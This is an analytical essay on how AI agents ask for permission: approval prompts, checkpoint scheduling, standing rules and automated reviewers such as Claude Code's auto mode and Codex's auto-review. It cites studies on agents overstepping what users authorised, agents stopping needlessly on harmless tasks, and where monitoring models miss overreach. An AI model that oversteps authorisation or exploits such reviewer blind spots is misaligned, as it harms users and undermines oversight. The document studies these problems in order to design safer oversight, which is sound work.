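If people approve nearly everything, an agent that needs their approval may be little safer than one that doesn't. Feng and colleagues make this claim about their two highest levels of autonomy but offer no data for it. The claim is sound as a point about capability, because requiring approval doesn't make an agent any less able to do harm.

Approval prompts reduce harm only when users refuse dangerous requests. If users refuse a fraction *c* of those requests, approval leaves 1 − *c* of the harm that full autonomy would cause, assuming the agent attempts the same actions either way and each does equal harm. For Anthropic's testers, the remaining share was 86% overall and about 95% after 50 or more prompts, so approval prevented little of the harm. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, it was 55% with an ordinary prompt and 24% when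 the prompt stated the consequence, so approval prevented a substantial share.

Neither experiment quite matches the agent Feng and colleagues had in mind, which might contact its approver only a few times a day. Anthropic's testers answered dozens of prompts, most of them presumably routine. Someone who gets three requests a day, each about a payment or a deletion, is more likely to read them, though Feng and colleagues still worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level of autonomy.

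An approval prompt also gives some protection even when the user doesn't read it carefully. If Ruth's assistant tries to buy a plane ticket at three in the morning, it has to wait until she wakes up. She can then stop a purchase she didn't want at all, even if she doesn't check the date of the flight.

However, prompts can make people overconfident. Suppose Ruth gives her assistant access to more accounts because she expects to approve each action, and the assistant attempts more dangerous actions as a result. If she catches only 13.6% of them, as the testers did, an increase of about 16% in dangerous attempts would cancel out the benefit of asking her.

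## When an agent should stop and ask

Ruth's attention is limited, so her assistant should interrupt her only when the benefit of her answer is likely to outweigh the disruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) turned this idea into a calculation. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email its user opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

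Horvitz gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1 that depends on what the program does and whether the user wanted the service. The following values are invented.

| What the program does | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If *p* is the chance that the user wants the appointment, acting is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 on average, asking is worth 0.9*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), and doing nothing is worth 0.4*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). The program should choose whichever is highest. With these values, it should do nothing when *p* is below 17%, ask when *p* is between 17% and 87.5%, and act when *p* is higher. Asking is second best whether or not the user wants the appointment, but it's a good hedge when the program is unsure. If the user can easily delete an unwanted appointment, so that the value of adding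 one rises from 0 to 0.6, the program should start acting at 50%.

LookOut is an easier case than Ruth's assistant. Its mistakes did little harm because the user still had to save the appointment. It also asked users what they wanted, which they knew, whereas a permission prompt often requires the user to spot a mistake, which they can miss.

### A rule for permission prompts

A simple rule that allows for missed mistakes is to ask before an action when

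*e* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Here *e* is the chance that the action is wrong, *q* is the chance that the user catches the error if the agent asks, *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *c* is the loss from interrupting the user. The loss from interrupting includes her time, the delay, and any good actions she refuses by mistake.

Suppose the assistant gets 2% of bookings wrong, and asking Ruth first takes a minute of her time, which costs her $0.50 at $30 an hour. The table shows what asking is worth for a $200 booking she can't cancel and for one she can. When she can cancel, a mistake costs her $24.50 on average, because she usually notices in time and pays only a small fee.

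| Booking | Ruth catches every error | Ruth catches 13.6% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Can't cancel (*L* = $200) | $4.00 | $0.54 |
| Can cancel (*L* = $24.50) | $0.49 | $0.07 |

If Ruth reviews perfectly, the benefit of the first prompt is eight times the burden of interrupting her. If she is only as attentive as the paid testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the benefit barely exceeds the burden. For the booking she can cancel, the prompt isn't quite justified even if she reviews it perfectly.

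A prompt can be worth having under the rule and still leave an action unsafe. If a wrong action would cost $50,000, the expected loss without a prompt is $1,000 per action. A prompt to the inattentive Ruth is worth $136, so the assistant should ask. But $864 of the expected loss remains, so the action needs a better safeguard than her approval.

*c* is also easy to underestimate, because each prompt can make people less careful with the others. Suppose Ruth already answers 20 prompts a day, each about an action with an expected loss of $4, and one more prompt makes her one percentage point less likely to catch an error in each of them. That costs her 20 × $4 × 0.01 = $0.80, more than the value of the minute she spends reading the extra prompt.

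### Asking what the user wants

Ruth can answer some questions even if she can't spot errors. If she asks for "the usual hotel" and has stayed at two, she can say which one she meant.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies reasoning like Horvitz's to such questions, using a method called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its action. REVOIR asks the question only if that improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

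An agent should ask when the answer could change what it does, rather than whenever it is uncertain. An assistant booking a seat for Ruth may not know whether she prefers the window or the aisle, but asking her is pointless if only middle seats are left.

On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a version that always asked. Language models simulated the users, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would react to the questions.

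Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions where the user could correct a wrong answer. It often found no advantage in asking first over answering and waiting for a correction. By the same reasoning, if Ruth can cancel free of charge, her assistant could book one of the two hotels and tell her which, but otherwise it should ask first.

A question about the user's goal is much more useful early in a task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers removed a detail from each task's instructions and supplied it at a set point during the agent's work. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three tries, on a benchmark of short tasks (6 to 20 actions).

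| When the agent got the missing detail | Detail about the goal | Detail about which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal does most of its later work for the wrong purpose, whereas one that lacks a data source can sometimes find it by searching. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a detail about the goal loses nearly all its value if the agent receives it after the first 10% of the work. That is slightly too strong, since a detail provided at 30% still produced about a quarter of the improvement it produced at 10%. The samples were small, so differences of a few points mean little.

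When Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, far too late for a question about the goal. Every task was missing information, so asking in half of the sessions isn't obviously too much, though the researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier".

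### Checkpoints in a long task

An agent that understands the goal can still make mistakes along the way. For *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), researchers watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and editing an image. People usually followed the same sequence:

1. They confirmed whether the final result looked right.
2. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by reading the agent's steps from the beginning.
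3. They corrected the first wrong step.
4. They waited while the agent redid everything from that step onwards.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. By then, one early mistake could have spoiled the whole run.

Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total time a task takes. For each step, its inputs are the agent's chance of success and the time it takes to confirm a result, inspect the step and redo it. It assumes that one error makes all later work wrong and that the user always notices at the next check. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the expected remaining time for every possible next checkpoint and chooses the one with the shortest. It places more checks around unreliable steps. In a 16-step simulation, it scheduled checks at nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and only at the final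 result when the agent got 99% right.

Forty-eight people then tested the model's checkpoints, each supervising simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Checking along the way cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred it, while seven preferred checking only at the end.

Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every run in the timing comparison contained an error, so the average saving would be smaller for an agent that often makes none. The agent's own work took up 78% of the time, so someone who does other things while it works would gain less from a shorter wait and might mind the interruptions more.

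### How far apart should the checks be?

A rough formula gives a sense of the right interval without the full model. Suppose the agent makes an error on a share *p* of its steps, each step takes *t* seconds, and each check costs *c* seconds. If the user checks every *k* steps, checking costs *c*/*k* seconds per step. An error falls halfway through the interval on average, so the agent has to redo about *k*/2 steps, which costs *ptk*/2 seconds per step. The total is smallest when

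*k* = √(2*c*/(*pt*)).

This is a simplification. It ignores diagnosis time and assumes that errors are rare and that the user catches them all.

If a check takes 20 seconds, a step takes 10 seconds and the error rate is 5%, the best interval between checks is about 9 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the best interval is about 28 steps, so an agent that is ten times as reliable needs about a third as many checks. The exact interval matters little. At the 5% error rate, checking every 18 steps instead of every 9 raises the combined time for checks and rework from about 4.5 to 5.6 seconds per step. Similarly, in simulations by Zhou and colleagues, randomly placed checkpoints did almost as well as the model's when there were about as many.

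Estimating the error rate is harder. Participants in the experiment considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few checks, but that task had the highest error rate per step. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an agent's benchmark results and updating the estimate after each success or failure. Suppose Ruth's assistant starts with 2 errors in 100 bookings, then makes 100 more without an error. Its estimated error rate falls to 1%. If Ruth catches 13.6% of errors, a prompt about the $200 booking is now worth only $0.27, too little to justify asking. But Ruth may never book 100 flights, so the estimate would have to combine many users' bookings. Zhou and colleagues also warn that agents often do better on benchmarks than in real work, so estimates based on benchmarks would lead to too few checks.

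### Irreversible steps need their own check

The interval formula counts an error only as the time needed to redo the work. This doesn't work when a step is irreversible. Suppose the assistant misreads 12 March as 3 December, pays for a non-refundable flight at step 6, books a hotel for the same date at step 7 and tells the organiser at step 8. If Ruth checks at step 9, she finds the mistake too late to prevent any of these actions. Shortening the interval to five steps wouldn't reliably help, because the assistant might still be comparing fares at step 5.

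The check has to come just before the payment, once the assistant has settled on the flight and the price, and a later check can't replace it. The ask-or-act rule still determines whether the payment needs a check at all, and a $2 bus ticket probably doesn't.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit later corrections. Once Ruth has paid for the December flight, every option for March includes the cost of a wasted ticket. The loss *L* for that step should therefore include both the fare and the damage to the rest of the trip. The checkpoint model leaves such losses out because it measures loss only in time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could add mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

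### Approving a plan or approving each step

Ruth could instead approve the assistant's plan at the start, when a mistaken goal is easiest to correct. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit its plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the share of correct results for all six tasks together and for three of them.

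| Task | Neither | Checked actions | Edited the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing a weekday alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

None of the overall differences was statistically significant, but individual tasks show the limits of each kind of check. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Participants who checked the actions couldn't fix this because they had no way to add the missing step. In the Japan task, the plan was fine and the mistake came later, so only people who checked the actions could catch it.

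When participants could edit the plans, all three that began with a perfect quality rating also got worse on average. Participants were bad at recognising flawed plans, too. In each of the three tasks with a flawed plan, between 79% and 97% of those who couldn't edit it said they trusted it. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical layout made them look right.

The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. Even with a perfect plan, they got about a third of the tasks wrong. In nearly half of those failures, they couldn't produce a valid action at all, which is probably much rarer today. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how current agents perform. Some of the damage to good plans may also have come from the rigid format, which required each main step to correspond to exactly one action. The finding that people trust a neat but flawed plan is more likely to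 still hold, because newer models write more convincing plans.

Approving a plan also leaves most of the details open. If Ruth agrees to "find a flight, book it and tell the organiser", she has approved the steps but hasn't seen the date, the fare or the email. She would do well to check that the plan has the right goal, let the assistant search freely, and then check the payment and the email separately.

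### What the prompt should show

A prompt can come at the right moment and still fail because it leaves out what Ruth needs to know, as "Allow send_email?" does. A better prompt would read: "Tell the organiser and 14 other people that you will speak on 3 December. You asked for 12 March. You can't take this email back." It gives the effect of the action, the recipients and whether she can undo it. It also puts her original request beside the action, so she is likely to notice the wrong date.

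Hossain and colleagues based their consequence-oriented prompt on four principles:

- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient.
- It states the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps that led to it.
- It links each claim to the recorded events behind it, and shows where evidence is missing.

According to the prompt in the invoice example, the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction to send only totals.

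People who saw this prompt approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those who saw an ordinary one. They also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57.1%. But the prompt took more effort, with an average workload score of 43.0 compared with 27.3. Prompts like this are therefore best kept for actions where *L* is large.

The details should come from a record of what the software did, because an agent's own description can be wrong. In one travel task that Zhou and colleagues observed, the agent logged that it had clicked 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A record can also be incomplete. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor that supplies facts for their prompt, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A confident summary of a missed violation could mislead a reviewer who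 would have read the raw details more carefully.

The four principles don't include recoverability, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether showing it helps. The argument for showing it comes from the ask-or-act rule. Ruth can't tell how much care a request deserves unless she knows whether she could undo the action and how long that would take.

### Asking the agent instead

The agent would need less of Ruth's attention if it could question itself before committing to an action. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks in which each screen looks harmless on its own but the combination is dangerous. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

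The researchers replayed runs by the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the page where the next click would confirm the booking. In half of the replays, they first asked the model whether it should carry out the action as it stood. Asking lowered the rate of harmful confirmations by 5.3 percentage points when the model ran without extended reasoning and by 11.5 points with it. These gains are modest, since the model had confirmed the harmful booking in 78% and 52% of runs, respectively, in the main test. Asking reduced the completion of harmless tasks only slightly, by less than three points.

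The question worked better when the fact about the person was on the website's own record, cutting harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 points. When the model had read the fact several screens earlier in an email, it answered "stop" in only 2% to 14% of harmful tasks. Yet models with extended reasoning answered "stop" in 90% to 97% of harmful cases when the researchers showed them all the relevant pages together. Like the people reviewing invoices, the models judged better when someone had gathered the facts for them. An agent that questions itself before a payment should therefore first reread the user's request and the pages it relied on.

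Some newer models rarely need the extra question, but they stop too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never confirmed a harmful booking on the main tasks, but it stopped without confirming in 20.9% of the harmless ones. If each needless stop costs Ruth $0.50, the average is about 10 cents per harmless booking, a small price for avoiding a serious injury. But if the agent stops while she is on a plane and can't answer, she may lose the booking.

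## Permission rules set in advance and automated review

If Ruth can't answer her assistant while she is on a plane, a standing rule or automated review has to determine what it may do. With a standing rule, she decides beforehand whether the assistant may take a whole class of actions, must ask her each time, or must never take them. With automated review, a second AI model checks each action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to her.

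With automated review, Ruth delegates part of the supervision as well as the task, so she has to trust the reviewer too. Suppose her assistant gets 2% of bookings wrong and the reviewer misses a fifth of those. One booking in 250 is then wrong and goes uncaught. That may be a good rate, but Ruth has no easy way to measure it. If the reviewer runs on a model similar to the assistant's, it may also miss the mistakes the assistant is most likely to make.

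Standing rules can depend on a model's judgment as well. To apply "never delete anything", software has to identify which of an agent's tools delete things. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan used a model to sort tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, this method missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A rule that names one tool or account avoids this problem, but the user then has to know what the tools are called.

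### People who write rules mostly choose "ask"

Yan also ran an experiment in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

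One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and sending ten to the user. The third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

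| | Approved each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After adjustment for the action and the order, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

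In the automated review group, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, so people made every decision about overreach in that group too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model blocks overreach by itself.

The rules blocked so little mainly because most of them deferred the decision to a prompt. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

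It's harder to explain why these participants approved so much. The approval rates in the table aren't quite comparable, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so a more permissive group answered them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when everyone is counted, the assistant read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 who approved each action (35%). Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since the people with rules answered fewer prompts. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already been careful.

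Some of these approvals may also have been reasonable. A user who sees an offer of $12 travel insurance and accepts it has authorized the purchase, even if it wasn't part of the original request. Even in the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport. A questionnaire that participants answered before the simulated day provides better evidence of a problem. In 56 cases, someone had said the assistant should never do a particular thing and later got a prompt about it. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases.

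### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

Participants often had a firm preference but didn't turn it into a rule. The questionnaire gave two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a participant answered "never" to both or "do it automatically" to both, but participants set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases.

Suppose Ruth doesn't want her assistant to read her bank statements, and would say "never" if asked. When she writes the rule, she remembers that she sometimes needs proof of payment for an expense claim, so she chooses "ask" instead. A month later, the assistant offers to look through her recent transactions to help her budget for Denver. She didn't want this, but the offer sounds helpful and she is busy, so she agrees. She chose "ask" with expense claims in mind, but a "never" rule would also have covered cases she couldn't foresee.

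Choosing "ask" is often sensible when the categories are this broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. For private data, however, a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful, because every attempt the assistant made to read it in the experiment was overreach. Participants could not have known this, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

Narrower rules would be easier to commit to. Ruth might allow up to $40 for a taxi and rule out optional extras, which would have settled every purchase in the experiment. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules, for example by offering to allow messages to someone when the user keeps approving them. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Participants in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, so designers can't use that feeling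 to judge whether a set of rules protects anyone.

### Predicting what someone would allow

Software could also learn a person's rules from their past decisions. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about requests such as booking a flight. For each piece of data, they could tell the assistant to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it. In five questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't need.

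Participants' decisions depended on the subject and on how sensitive the data was. On average, they chose "always share" for 55.6% of data about entertainment but only 22.2% of data about finance. They withheld their Social Security number about 46% of the time even when the task required it. Their beliefs about what the task required also mattered, and they shared data they wrongly thought was necessary about 78% of the time. Older participants were less likely to choose "always share", and those who knew AI better were more likely to.

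Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict these choices. It gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with suggestions based on people who had decided similarly. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of the decisions. If the system handled only those, Ruth would still have to answer about 74 of every 100 requests, and the system would get one or two of the others wrong.

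The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a system that always shared would have been right 69% of the time. When this system had none of the person's earlier decisions, it was right slightly less often than that, at 66.9%. It would also have shared about 15% of the data that people had said never to share. It was right about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it refused when the person would have agreed.

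The test also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of all answers. In the rest, participants had told the assistant to ask again next time, much as Yan's participants did with their rules. A system that predicts firm preferences accurately may still be of little help to people who haven't formed any.

### How automated review works in Claude Code

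Anthropic calls its version of automated review "auto mode". It began as a preview for business teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and on 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most plans. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps. Current versions of Claude Code start in this mode on every plan unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise.

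Anthropic's documentation sets out the order in which the software handles each action:

1. It applies the user's own standing rules, with a few exceptions.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent learns why and can look for a safer way to continue.

Standing rules and automated review work together. The software suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.

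The reviewer receives the user's messages, the user's saved instructions for the project, and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. But without the explanations or results, if the agent tries to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

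The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flags. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside the project, and destroying files that existed before the session. It also checks whether the user authorized the specific action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The reviewer should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

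After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission. An "ask" rule always prompts the user. The user can approve a blocked action, but has to be specific. For example, telling the agent that it may overwrite a project's shared history isn't enough unless the user also says which part.

The reviewer also enforces limits that the user has only typed into the chat, such as "don't deploy until I've looked". It rereads these limits from the chat before each decision, so a limit can be lost if context compaction removes it, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a "never" rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

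Automated review doesn't replace the clarifying questions that help an agent early in a task. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking them, so a user who makes a vague request may get fewer chances to clarify it.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

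In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer's main weakness is therefore in judging what the user has authorised, which Ruth can judge best because she knows what she meant.

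An independent test found a much higher miss rate on vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but left the target or the risk unclear. Besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%).

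The two miss rates measure different things. Ji and colleagues chose tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs because it is hard to tell how much the user has authorized, and a model made the first judgment about which actions were wrong. The 81% miss rate also covers the whole system, so it would include edits in the project folder, which never reach the reviewer. This makes it a poor estimate of how often automated review fails in ordinary work, but it still supports giving the agent precise instructions.

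False alarms are a smaller problem, since the agent can usually find another way to continue, but they make it harder to tell how much the reviewer helps. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with 25 actions would include a block even if every action were harmless.

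### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

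Users chose their own mode, so this wasn't a randomized test. People may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more harm. Some of them may also have had broad "allow" rules that let most commands through without a prompt. In that case, the comparison would partly reflect commands that nobody reviewed.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automated ones, and ten in each group contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode to rule this out.

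The result agrees with the planted-command experiment, in which automated review blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Together they make it likely that automated review is safer than the approval most people give in practice, but they don't show how much safer. Anthropic could have settled the question when it changed the default by moving a random half of its users first and comparing serious harm per session between the two groups.

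### OpenAI's design

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

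| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Does the reviewer get the results of earlier actions? | No | Yes |
| Does it get the agent's messages to the user? | No | Yes |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent or bring back prompts | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 |

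OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, adds that the reviewer can look up missing facts but rarely does. It could use the earlier results to check whether job 123 came from a real list. But it also reads the agent's own account of its work, which Anthropic's reviewer never receives. Anthropic found that its reviewer caught less overreach when given this extra material. That may not hold for a different model, and neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

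The published rates don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's reviewer is better. OpenAI's refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and Anthropic's caught 83% of real ones, but the invented cases may have been easier. OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%, and some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct if users were approving requests without reading them.

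In both designs, the user depends on a judgment that is hard to inspect. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, which examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, criticized automated reviewers for offering users little transparency or control. Both companies now let users read and change the reviewer's instructions, which helps, but Ruth still can't tell from the instructions how the model will apply them to her next request.

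### Should a person still approve high-stakes actions?

Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and some of its customers already do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't want Claude acting for him when he communicates with others. Anthropic selected and published these accounts, but they are plausible. The second matches the reaction of the students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them the draft.

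The best argument for human approval is that the automated reviewer's errors are mostly about consent. A model can detect that a payment is large and final, but only Ruth knows whether she meant to make it. She may also want to make some decisions herself, even if the reviewer would get them right.

The usual reply is that people don't review carefully. In the earlier example of an action with an expected loss of $1,000, approval by someone as inattentive as the paid testers reduced the loss to $864. Automated review that misses 17% of the errors would reduce it to $170, so Ruth would have to catch more than 83% of them to do better.

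That reply assumes that Ruth has to choose between the two. If the reviewer goes first and she is then asked to approve whatever it lets through, catching only 5% of the remaining errors would save $8.50, and her minute is worth $0.50. Since few actions have such high stakes, she would get few of these prompts and could probably read them more carefully than the testers read theirs.

Current software doesn't necessarily work this way. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule applies before the reviewing model receives the action, so Ruth's approval appears to replace the automated check instead of adding to it. A careless user who sets "ask" for every dangerous action could then be less safe than one who leaves them all to the reviewer. A better design would run the review first and show Ruth any concerns along with the prompt. For actions she can already rule out, such as moving money out of her savings,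 a "never" rule is safer than either kind of review.
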